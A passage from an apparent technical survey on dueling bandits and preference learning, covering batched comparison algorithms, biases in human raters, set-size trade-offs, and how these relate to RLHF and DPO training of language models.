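| Rank-breaking | 4 | 2,912 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rank-breaking | 5 | 3,640 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
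| Pairs, one call | 2 | 1,456 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F | 2 | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |

These results do not support a trend in k. Averaged over the three tasks, the success rate with the full likelihood was 45%, 58% and 54% for sets of three, four and five, compared with 55% for pairs with one call. With rank-breaking, it was 54%, 60% and 48%. Success rose with each increase in set size from three to five in only two of the six combinations of task and training method. If set size made no difference, chance alone would produce about one such rise.

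The samples are also too small to rule out a trend. With the full likelihood, success at closing the door rose from 40% with sets of three to 54% with sets of five, but the changes in the five matched runs were −30, +30, −25, +10 and +85 percentage points. The average gain of 14 points has a standard error of about 21. Reliably detecting a true gain of that size would take nearly 90 runs per condition.

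The comparison between training methods is equally uncertain. For pressing the button with sets of five, the full likelihood reached 26% and rank-breaking reached 7% (p = 0.045). Katkuri and colleagues made nine such comparisons, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.405.

On the drawer task, using a single ranking of three pictures per stage reduced the number of calls to 182. Average success was 49% with the full likelihood and 55% with rank-breaking, compared with 89% for four pairs per stage and 92% for RL-VLM-F. The differences between the full likelihood and the two pairwise methods were not statistically significant, but five runs are too few to show that the methods are equally good. Two of the five full-likelihood runs had success rates of 0% and 15%, so one small ranking per stage was not a reliable substitute for four pairs.

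How the pictures were chosen seemed to matter more than how many were in a set. With one ranking of three per stage, choosing pictures from different stages of progress, rather than at random, raised average success from 27% to 93% in three matched runs. This probably overstates the benefit, because the three runs included the two worst of the original five. The two runs left out had reached 85% and 80% with random pictures.

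## What is lost when a batch of comparisons is fixed in advance?

Most of the algorithms described so far use each answer to choose the next query. This is often impractical when people supply the answers. If 200 raters are available, an algorithm that waits for one answer before asking the next question leaves 199 of them idle. Retraining a model after each answer can also take longer than answering the question. *Batched Dueling Bandits* gives the example of a search engine, where many users search at the same moment. Developers therefore often collect comparisons in batches.

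The number of comparisons, T, is separate from the number of batches, B. An experimenter with 10,000 comparisons can send them out all at once, in ten batches of 1,000, or one at a time. The raters do the same amount of work in each case, but if all 10,000 go out at once, no answer can influence which pairs the raters see.

### A schedule for eliminating arms

PCOMP, the simplest algorithm in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, compares every pair of remaining arms equally often within a batch. In batch r, the number of duels per pair is

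c(r) = T^(r/B), rounded down.

PCOMP then removes any arm that has lost to another arm whose win rate in that batch was above

1/2 + √(ln(6TN²B) / (2c(r))).

The early batches are small because poor arms still take part in them. Once only one arm is left, it plays itself.

With a million duels and three batches, c(r) grows by a factor of 100 each time. For arms with weights 4, 2 and 1, the schedule works as follows:

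| Batch | Duels per pair | Win rate needed to remove an arm | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80.7% | C drops out 46% of the time |
| 2 | 10,000 | 53.1% | B drops out, and so does C if it is still there |
| 3 | The remaining duels | – | A plays itself |

About 340 duels would be enough to separate A from B at this level of confidence. The schedule uses 10,100 because it has no batch size between 100 and 10,000. Average regret, measured as the sum of the two shortfalls, is about 5,900, almost all of it from the second batch.

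Changing the number of batches gives:

| Batches | Growth factor T^(1/B) | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 930 |
| 3 | 100 | 5,900 |
| 6 | 10 | 760 |
| 20 | 2 | 440 |

Two batches do better than three here only because the first batch, with 1,000 duels per pair, is large enough. If there were two arms and the better one won 55% of the time, 1,000 duels would rarely settle which was better. The algorithm would then have to use the other 999,000 duels on the same pair, and its regret would be about 50,000. With three batches, regret would be about 500.

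The proved bound on expected regret covers such unlucky cases. Apart from a constant factor, it is

N T^(1/B) ln(6TN²B) × sum of 1/Δ(i) over the arms that are not best.

A lower bound, which holds even under strong transitivity, also contains the factor T^(1/B). An algorithm has to fix the size of a batch before it knows how close the contests are, so any size is too large for some problems or too small for others. But the factor shrinks quickly as B grows. It is only 2 with log₂ T batches, or about 20 batches for a million duels and 30 for a billion.

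### Comparing fewer pairs

PCOMP's first batch contains every pair of arms, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 arms. SCOMP2, from the same paper, draws about √N arms at random, compares them with one another, and then compares an unbeaten one with all the remaining arms. With 100 arms, this takes about 150 pairs per stage, but each stage needs two batches. If another arm clearly beats the chosen arm, SCOMP2 switches to PCOMP and keeps only the arms that beat the chosen arm. The method relies on strong transitivity.

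In *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022) assume only that a Condorcet winner exists. They explain that RUCB is hard to run in batches because its choice of challenger can change after any duel. Their algorithm, C2B, chooses the arm that has provisionally beaten the most others as its candidate. It compares arms that the candidate has beaten only with the candidate, and compares every other arm with all the remaining arms.

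This second group lets the best arm recover from a poor start. In one of the paper's examples, arm 2 has beaten arms 3, 4 and 5, while arm 1, the best, has so far beaten only arm 2. Arm 2 is therefore the candidate. If arm 1 played only arm 2 from then on, it could never get enough wins to replace arm 2 as the candidate.

An algorithm that adapts only about twenty times can lose very little compared with one that adapts after every duel. With log₂ T batches, C2B's regret grows like N log T plus a term that does not depend on T. In simulations based on six real datasets, C2B used 16 batches for 100,000 duels or 19 for a million, and did about as well as RUCB on every dataset except one from Yahoo's search data. With six more batches, it beat RUCB on all six datasets and was close to RMED on all but the Yahoo data. SCOMP2 also came close to RMED1 in its own tests, though Agarwal and colleagues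 later found that its results varied between runs.

These schedules repeat the same pair hundreds or thousands of times. A search engine can do this, but an experimenter who pays raters usually can't afford to. For *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022) paid nearly 36 cents per judgment and needed a different person for each repeat of a pair. At that price, the 10,000 duels between A and B in the second batch would cost about $3,600. Their whole project collected little more than 10,000 judgments. With paid raters, a batch normally has to contain many different pairs, and the algorithm has to decide which pairs to put in the same batch.

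### Why the best single questions make a poor batch

If a rule that picks the most informative pair is run ten times to fill a batch of ten, it picks the same pair every time, because no answers arrive between choices. Forbidding exact repeats helps little if the options vary continuously, because the second-best pair is usually almost identical to the best.

Repeating a comparison wastes more when the raters are more reliable. If two arms are initially equally likely to be the better one, and the better arm wins each duel with probability 2/3, a second duel between them adds 89% as much information as the first. This falls to 40% if the better arm wins with probability 0.9, and to zero if raters never make mistakes.

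Thompson sampling has a related problem. Separate draws from a wide posterior favour different arms, but they agree more often as the posterior narrows. If A is the best arm with probability 0.9, four independent draws all pick A 66% of the time. In the earlier example of Double Thompson Sampling, about 97 of every 100 pairs drawn from the same posterior would match A with itself. This keeps regret low, but it is a poor use of a batch meant for learning.

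In principle, the algorithm could choose the batch with the highest joint information gain, which is

uncertainty about the weights now − expected uncertainty after all the answers in the batch.

A near-copy of another question adds little to this total, so the measure favours variety without a separate rule. But checking every batch is impractical, because there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200, and each batch has 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

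A less computationally demanding approach builds the batch one pair at a time and updates the model provisionally after each choice, as if the answer had arrived. González and colleagues use imagined answers to evaluate a single duel. They update the model once for each possible winner and weight the two results by their predicted probabilities. Doing this for a batch takes a lot of computation, because by the tenth pair there are 512 combinations of earlier answers to consider. Imagining only one answer per pair is faster, but the algorithm must discard these guesses when the real answers arrive, or it will count them as evidence.

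The feature-based rule described earlier doesn't need imagined answers, because its matrix V records which pairs the algorithm has compared but not who won. In the two-feature example, a batch of ten chosen without updating V would contain only duels between B and C. If the algorithm updates V after each choice, A against C becomes equally uncertain after five repeats of B against C, so the batch contains seven or eight duels between B and C and two or three between A and C.

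### Varied batches for robots

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) asked people which of two robot movements they preferred. Each movement has a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. In five simulated tasks, choosing one question at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per question. Choosing questions in batches of ten cut this to about four to six seconds.

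Batching accounts for only part of this saving. The one-at-a-time method searched a continuous range of movements, while the batch methods chose from 500,000 pairs generated in advance.

The batch methods first keep the 200 pairs that are most informative on their own, then select ten of them:

- **Greedy selection** takes the ten most informative pairs.
- **Medoid selection** sorts the pairs into ten clusters by their differences in features and takes the most central pair from each.
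- **Boundary medoid selection** does the same, but uses only pairs on the outer edge of the feature space.
- **Successive elimination** repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and drops the less informative one, until ten remain.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, added a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. In its simplest form, the method scores a batch of two questions by

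q₁² q₂² (1 − s²),

where q is how informative each question is and s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. If the first question has q = 1, a near-copy with q = 0.95 and s = 0.9 gives a score of 0.17. A different question with q = 0.7 and s = 0.1 gives 0.49, so it is the better addition even though it is less informative by itself. For larger batches, the score is the determinant of a matrix, and the algorithm adds the question that raises it most.

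The new method learned fastest in four of five tasks, and successive elimination was fastest in the fifth. Greedy selection came last overall. A direct search for the highest joint information gain came third because Biyik and colleagues limited its running time to that of the slowest batch method. The simulated users never made mistakes, so repeating a question was worthless, and the results probably exaggerate the benefit of variety for real raters.

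These experiments give only a rough idea of how much information batching loses. In a simple linear system with noisy answers, Bıyık and Sadigh found that choosing one question at a time needed fewer questions than any batch method. Choosing one at a time did worse than batches in two other tasks, which they attribute to its continuous search getting stuck. They also tested successive elimination on ten people. About 70 answers were enough for sensible simulated driving and 100 for throwing a ball at a basket, but they did not test the one-at-a-time method on people.

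The theoretical guarantee for greedy selection and successive elimination is very cautious. With b questions per batch, they need at most b ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy to rule out 1 − ε times as much of the posterior. For b = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 23 times as many. The factor of ten arises because the proof counts only the most informative question in each batch.

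Both papers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because early answers change the model most. PCOMP also enlarges its batches, but does so to avoid repeating duels with poor arms.

### A batch that one person judges together

*Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues, 2020) uses "batch" to mean a set of k options that someone judges together. Its example is food, which changes with age, so tasters should try all the new versions at once. The manufacturer therefore has to settle every recipe in the set before anyone has tasted any of them.

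One of their methods chooses the set with the highest joint expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the best option in the set exceeds the best current estimate, counting zero if none does. If a recipe has a 50% chance of being one point better and otherwise is no better, a set with two copies of it has an expected improvement of 0.5. A set with two independent recipes, each with those same chances, has an expected improvement of 0.75. Their other method makes k separate posterior draws and takes the best option from each.

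Siivola and colleagues found no clear difference in results between sets of two to six options when the same total number of options had been tested. Sixty options make 30 pairs but only ten sets of six, so with sets of six the algorithm could adapt only a third as often as with pairs, yet there was no obvious loss. Each result was an average over only ten runs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

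*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports clearly better results with sets of four options than with pairs. But it compares them after the same number of queries, so the sets of four contain twice as many options in total, and the two findings are compatible.

Astudillo and colleagues also found that joint expected improvement can stall. Once the current best option is well known, including it again offers no improvement, so the method leaves it out. This is sensible when scores are directly observable, but with preferences, comparing new options with the current best is one of the main ways to find out whether they are better. They proved that regret under this method can stay above a fixed positive level forever. Their alternative maximises the expected utility of the best option in the set, without subtracting the current best estimate, and keeps comparing good options with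 new ones. A batch therefore needs variety, but it should still leave room for the current best option.

### Swiss tournaments and human feedback

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared ways of choosing pairs for training reward models. They simulated 100 items whose true values followed a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. Before allowing for ties, the better of two items 100 points apart had about a 64% chance of winning. Equally good items tied a third of the time. They measured success by the correlation between the estimated and true values.

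Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, adapts the Swiss tournament used in chess, which pairs players with similar scores in each round. The first round is random. Later rounds favour pairs with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins, and drop pairs whose result is nearly certain. Each round spreads its pairs across all the items, which limits the risk, described earlier, of endlessly repeating an even contest.

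The baselines were:

- the Bradley–Terry model with random pairs, the usual approach in language model training;
- Borda scores and Elo ratings, the running scores used in chess, each with random pairs or with every possible pair;
- an ordinary Swiss tournament, with or without random rounds at the start.

They tested budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, using 100 random seeds.

| Comparisons | Result |
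|---|---|
| About 550 | Only the full Swiss tournaments consistently beat Bradley–Terry with random pairs |
| Up to about 15,000 | Swiss InfoGain has the highest correlation over most of the range |
| Above 15,000 | Borda scores from every possible pair are clearly better than Swiss InfoGain |
| Above 17,500 | Bradley–Terry with random pairs also overtakes Swiss InfoGain |

Swiss InfoGain does not use these larger budgets. It stops when it runs out of informative pairs, on average before 2,500 comparisons, so the other methods overtake it only with six or seven times as much data. Elsewhere, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say it uses a ninth of the 4,950 comparisons needed to cover every pair, or about 550. At 2,500, the saving would be only about twofold.

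The results also don't show how much of the advantage comes from choosing better pairs, because the reported methods differ in how they estimate values as well as in how they choose pairs. None of them fits the Bradley–Terry model to the pairs from a Swiss tournament. All the raters were simulated and had a fixed value for each item.

Swiss InfoGain also has to wait for answers many times. If each of the 100 items appears at most once per round, a round has at most 50 comparisons, so 2,500 comparisons take at least 50 rounds. Random pairs need only one batch. The study did not test a tournament limited to five or ten rounds, and that test would be more useful to a team with many raters and slow retraining.

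## How do human raters depart from the models?

The guarantees in earlier sections assume that preferences stay fixed, that errors depend only on how far apart two arms are in quality, that the odds of choosing one arm over another don't depend on which other arms are shown, and that people judge large sets as reliably as pairs. People violate the first three assumptions to varying degrees, and there is little direct evidence on the fourth.

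### Unstable preferences

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of language model answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points.

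These figures do not by themselves contradict the models. In the running example, A beats C with probability 0.8. If a rater's two judgments of that pair are independent, they match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

Variation that is not random is a more serious problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some raters have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, while others respond to wording or order. A third group may answer consistently but interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, repeating the questions will not reveal the difference.

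When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing feedback data, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, so collecting more of the same data would not cancel it out. The reversals alone don't establish this bias, because removing raters at random would also reverse some close majorities.

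Consistent raters can still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their ratings never changed by more than one point. But agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking raters the same question twice therefore cannot determine whose preferences an algorithm should optimize for.

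### Errors unrelated to quality

Some errors come from inattention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who judges carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random:

P(i beats j) = η × P(i, j) + (1 − η)/2.

With η = 0.8, every margin shrinks by a fifth, so telling two arms apart takes about 1.6 times as many duels. The order of the arms doesn't change, but the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits lopsided contests. Suppose three arms have weights of 100, 10 and 1. The recorded odds between neighbours are 4.8 to 1, so the model would predict odds of 23 to 1 between the first and last. The actual odds are only 8 to 1, because random picks give even a very weak arm a 10% chance of winning.

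Raters' attention can also fade. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people labelling texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where their long runs became more common. Fading attention could hurt a bandit algorithm more than a random design, because the algorithm leaves the closest comparisons until last, when the raters may be tired.

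*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) found no such decline among paid online workers who matched photographs of celebrities. Workers who completed more tasks were slightly more accurate, though the number of tasks explained less than 3% of the variation. But this compares different workers, so if careful people stay longer, this could hide a decline in each person's accuracy.

The position of an answer also made a difference of 5.1% to how often raters preferred it in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). But in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), students who compared projects showed no significant tendency to favour either the last ones they had seen (p = 0.91) or the first.

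A small bias can still mislead an algorithm that distinguishes a champion from a challenger, as RUCB does. If the screen always shows the champion in the favoured position, an equally good challenger might win only about 47.5% of duels, and the algorithm would eventually treat this as a real difference. Randomising the positions prevents this. For data already collected with such biases, *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) extends the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the effect of irrelevant display features alongside item quality. On real crowdsourced data, its rankings were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

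Raters also differ in how readily they declare a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that tie rates among experts judging aesthetic quality ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and that those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Counting a tie as half a win for each arm makes the preferences of raters who often declare ties look weaker. For example, A scores 0.70 with a rater who never declares ties and picks A in 70% of duels, but 0.65 with a rater who declares ties in a quarter of duels and picks A in 70% of the rest.

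### How a third option changes a preference

Suppose a shopper is choosing between cheap headphones and a better, more expensive pair. Adding a third pair can change the choice. If the third pair costs even more, the better pair may start to look like a sensible compromise. A third pair that costs as much as the better pair but sounds worse makes the better pair look like good value, which psychologists call the attraction or decoy effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard test for this effect, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. One group chooses between two comparable products, and another group also sees a decoy that is clearly worse than only one of them.

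The attraction effect is hard to correct for because it depends on the exact decoy. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that, in studies of people, a poorly placed decoy can produce almost no attraction effect or even reverse it.

A similar option can also split the vote, as *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) explains. This matters particularly for text, where many answers say the same thing in different words. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) illustrates it with three messages: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of raters prefer "dog" and the other half prefer either of the other two, between which everyone is indifferent. "Dog" wins half of its duels against "cat". When all three appear together, "dog" still wins half the time, but "cat" and "feline" win only a quarter each. The estimated chance that "dog"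 beats "cat" then depends on the feedback and how the analyst uses it:

| Data and method | Estimated chance that "dog" beats "cat" |
|---|---|
| Duels between the two | 50% |
| Winners of sets of three | 67% |
| Equal numbers of both, pooled | 57% |
| Rankings of three, full Plackett–Luce likelihood | 44% |
| Rankings of three, split into pairs | 50% |

More data would not correct the wrong figures, and the pooled figure would change with the mix of sets shown. If the set had nine interchangeable words for a cat, "dog" would win nine times as often as any one of them. Rank-breaking gives the right answer here because each rater orders "dog" and "cat" the same way with or without "feline". The full likelihood is more precise than rank-breaking when Plackett–Luce holds, but it can be more misleading when it doesn't.

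Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, developed a test for such effects. Their model gives every ordered pair of options a number u(x, z), which measures how much the presence of z helps or harms x. The chance of choosing x from a set S is

P(x wins in S) ∝ exp(sum of u(x, z) over the other options z in S).

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a special case of Seshadri and colleagues' model, so a likelihood-ratio test can check whether the model's extra parameters are needed. They applied the test to 8,186 transport choices in the San Francisco Bay Area and strongly rejected independence (p = 10⁻⁷). Their model also predicted new choices better than a mixture model in which each group of travellers satisfied independence, so a few distinct types of traveller do not fully explain the result. *DeepHalo* (2026) extends the model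 to the joint effects of several other options.

Seshadri and colleagues also proved that data from sets of a single size can't determine the parameters of their model. If people shown three options choose them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, any set of duel probabilities is still possible. An experimenter who only shows sets of four therefore can't tell from those choices what people would prefer in pairs. A simple check is to show some pairs both alone and with a third option.

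### Comparing and rating the same items

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person to give numerical scores or to choose between pairs of the same items. They then converted the scores into pairwise results. A later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives revised figures:

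| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
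| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster in every task and more accurate in the five with a correct answer. The last two tasks, which are the closest to judging written answers, have no correct answer, so error there means disagreement between people. Comparing made little difference to that disagreement. For taglines, the disagreement rate of 44% is not far below the 50% expected from random choices. Each comparison also gives less information than a numerical score, so lower error doesn't necessarily mean better estimates.

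Scores differ from direct comparisons by more than added noise, so old ratings are a poor substitute for duels. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) found that pairwise results derived from scores differed from direct comparisons most clearly in the more subjective tasks, which involved ages, search results and taglines.

Comparisons also did better than ratings in other studies, though not always by much. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), 100 people judged videos of computer-generated gestures. Comparing was about six seconds faster per page than rating, but agreement beyond chance was low for both, at 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the rank correlation between each expert and the group was 0.78 to 0.92 for pairwise comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for scores.

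Comparing can lose its time advantage over rating when reading takes up most of the task. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions, and comparing was not clearly faster than rating. Once someone has read two long answers, extra questions about them take little extra time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) measured an average of 419 seconds for one choice between two long responses. Asking people also to mark the passages they liked and disliked raised this by only 9%, to 455 seconds.

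Raters take longer to compare pairs chosen to be informative. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), an expert ranked 50 medical images, once by comparing every pair and once with an algorithm that chose the pairs. The algorithm needed about 210 comparisons instead of 1,225. But the average comparison took 3.17 seconds instead of 1.23, so total time fell only from 25.1 to 10.6 minutes. Bandit papers that count savings in duels may similarly overstate how much working time is saved.

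### Larger sets and best–worst questions

*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* tested set size directly by having online workers sort 40 squares by area in groups of 5, 10 or 20. The combined order was perfect with groups of 5 and 10, while scores on a seven-point scale gave a rank correlation of only 0.78 with the true order. Few workers accepted groups of 20, and the experimenters stopped that test after several hours. The perfect orders are weak evidence that people can accurately rank ten essays, because squares are easy to compare. At least five people also judged every pair, so a majority vote could hide individual mistakes.

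Another approach, used in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to ask users for one judgment between two groups of simulated robot movements. Users made slightly fewer errors with groups than with single pairs, which the paper attributes to misjudgments averaging out within each group. A judgment between groups of eight and five implies 40 pairwise results, but robots trained on all of them often got stuck on poor behaviour. The system therefore uses only eight of those results, chosen so that every movement appears at least once.

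In a best–worst question, the rater names the best and worst items in a set instead of ranking them all. With four items, the best beats the other three and the middle two both beat the worst, so the two choices settle five of the six pairs. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown. With k items, the two choices settle 2k − 3 pairs, which is only 17 of 45 when k is ten. An item's score is usually the share of its appearances in which raters call it best minus the share in which they call it worst.

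When a rater picks the best and worst of four items, the picks imply a result for every pair except the middle two. Treating these results as separate duels introduces a slight bias, because the missing pair is always two items that the rater would rank next to each other. If the four items follow the Plackett–Luce model with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, the recorded odds of the first beating the third are about 4.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

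*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best–worst questions with a nine-point scale. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, giving about 64,000 responses for each method. To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split the responses into random halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.98 for best–worst questions and 0.95 for ratings. When workers rated the same term twice, they changed their rating 37% of the time.

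Best–worst questions reached a reliability of 0.95 with 30% as many responses as the rating scale. But each question contains four terms, so workers read 12 terms for every 10 they would have rated. The extra reading takes little time when the terms are single words, but with long answers it could make best–worst questions slower overall, despite the fewer responses.

The advantage was larger for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best–worst questions and 0.17 with ratings. Correlations tend to be lower within such a narrow group, but workers' ratings of these phrases also varied more than usual. So their errors depended on the kind of phrase as well as on how far apart two phrases were. But best–worst questions aren't always highly reliable. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) used them to judge how closely related sentences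 were in African and Asian languages, and reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across datasets.

### A dueling bandit experiment with paid judges

Yan and colleagues wanted to find the best passage for each of 50 search queries, using as few human judgments as possible. They first simulated several algorithms with 100 items and a budget of 1,000 comparisons. In one test, the better item in every pair won with probability 0.75. Double Thompson Sampling, which did well in long simulations with five arms, found the best item in only 124 of 1,000 runs. Another algorithm, MergeDTS, found it in 108. MergeDTS also requested at least one pair 31 to 93 times per run, and repeating a pair that often is impractical with paid judges.

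A simpler method by Clarke and colleagues compares each item with at least seven random others and discards items that win less than about half the time. It repeats this until no more than nine items remain, then compares every remaining pair. Its winners included the best item in 502 runs, though it returned a tie in nearly half of all runs. This was the only algorithm that Yan and colleagues tried with people, so the experiment does not show how the others would perform with real judges.

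The judges were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, who earned $2 for ten comparisons and three test questions. Each test question paired a good answer with an irrelevant passage. Yan and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who got more than a quarter of these questions wrong, which left 10,697 judgments. Each query had between 5 and 130 candidate passages, with an average of 31.

To check the results, Yan and colleagues collected a second round of judgments on the finalists. The rounds shared a winning passage for only 22 of the 50 queries. Combining the two rounds reduced the number of winners, including ties, from 75 to 66.

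Exact duplicates in the collection, unnoticed until the experiment was over, provided another check. For ten queries that had gone through at least one round of elimination, the candidates included copies of the winning passage, 12 in all. Nine of these copies finished in the top five, but three did not, despite being identical to a winner. The method was therefore fairly good at producing a shortlist but much less reliable at identifying a single best passage.

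### Response time and strength of preference

A duel shows which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so response time could provide this information without extra queries. But response time also depends on the rater and the length of the text, and a slow reader who decides easily may take longer than a fast reader who hesitates.

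Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare response times only within similar groups, such as duels judged by the same person. They sort the duels in a group from fastest to slowest and train a reward model to predict that order. If sⱼ is the winner's utility minus the loser's in the jth fastest duel, the likelihood is

product over j of exp(sⱼ) / (1 + sum of exp(sₗ) over duels l from j onwards).

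This is a Plackett–Luce ranking of duels instead of answers. The 1 represents an imaginary duel with no difference in utility. It always comes last, which pushes the model to give each winner a higher utility than the loser. Suppose the model's utility gaps for three duels are 2, 1 and 0.5. The likelihood is 0.18 if wider gaps had faster responses and 0.03 if the order was reversed. With only one duel in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

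In simulations where wider gaps between options led to faster responses, ResponseRank matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with 61% to 83% of the data. But response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 workers compared language model answers, with four workers judging each pair. They suggest that the recorded times also included answering other questions about each pair. Reading time may have added to the problem, because a few seconds of hesitation are hard to detect in a task that takes several minutes.

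Agreement between the four raters was a better measure of preference strength. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched Bradley–Terry's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Unlike response time, agreement requires several people to judge the same pair.

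### A budget for choosing k

The best set size depends on how long people take to read each answer and to sort the set. The only measured time in this example is the 419 seconds for a choice between two long answers. The way it is divided is an assumption:

- 60 seconds to read the prompt
- 160 seconds to read each answer
- 39 seconds of sorting for each pair in the set

A ranking of k answers then takes

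60 + 160k + 39 × k(k − 1)/2 seconds.

For nearly equal answers under the Plackett–Luce model, the evidence from a full ranking is proportional to

k − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k).

This is 0.5 for a duel and 7.07 for a ranking of ten, so the ranking is worth about 14 duels. The last column of the table is based on the further assumption that the spread of a rater's errors grows by 5% of its level in a duel for every answer beyond two. Because evidence is inversely proportional to the square of the spread, a ranking of ten then loses almost half its value.

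| k | Minutes per set | Worth in duels | Duels' worth per hour, equal accuracy | Duels' worth per hour, growing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 3.8 | 14.8 | **12.2** |
| 5 | 20.8 | 5.4 | 15.6 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 26.8 | 7.1 | **15.9** | 11.1 |
| 8 | 40.5 | 10.6 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 56.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 7.6 |

If accuracy is the same at every set size, sets of six are best, but anything from five to eight is almost as good. If errors grow by 5% per extra answer, the best size is four, and if they grow by 10%, it is three. If sorting took no time and accuracy did not fall, evidence per hour would keep rising with k.

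Smaller sets work better when answers are short, because sorting then takes up more of the total time. If reading the prompt, reading each answer and comparing each pair all take five seconds, the best set size is four if accuracy is equal and three if errors grow by 5%.

If raters name only the winner, pairs are best for long answers. Suppose finding the best of three takes two comparisons of 39 seconds each. A set of three then takes 10.3 minutes and is worth 1.33 duels, which gives 7.8 duels per hour, compared with 8.6 for pairs.

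The result depends most on how quickly errors grow with set size, which nobody appears to have measured for long written answers. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both scores and comparisons on a few questions with known answers before choosing between them. A similar pilot with sets of two, four and six would measure both the sorting times and the error rates.

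## How are language models trained with actively chosen comparisons?

Nearly every part of preference training has a counterpart in the dueling bandit problem. The prompt is the context, the candidate answers are the arms, and a rater's choice between two answers is a duel. The reward model provides the current estimate of how good each answer is, so it corresponds to the posterior.

Developers usually train language models on comparisons in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

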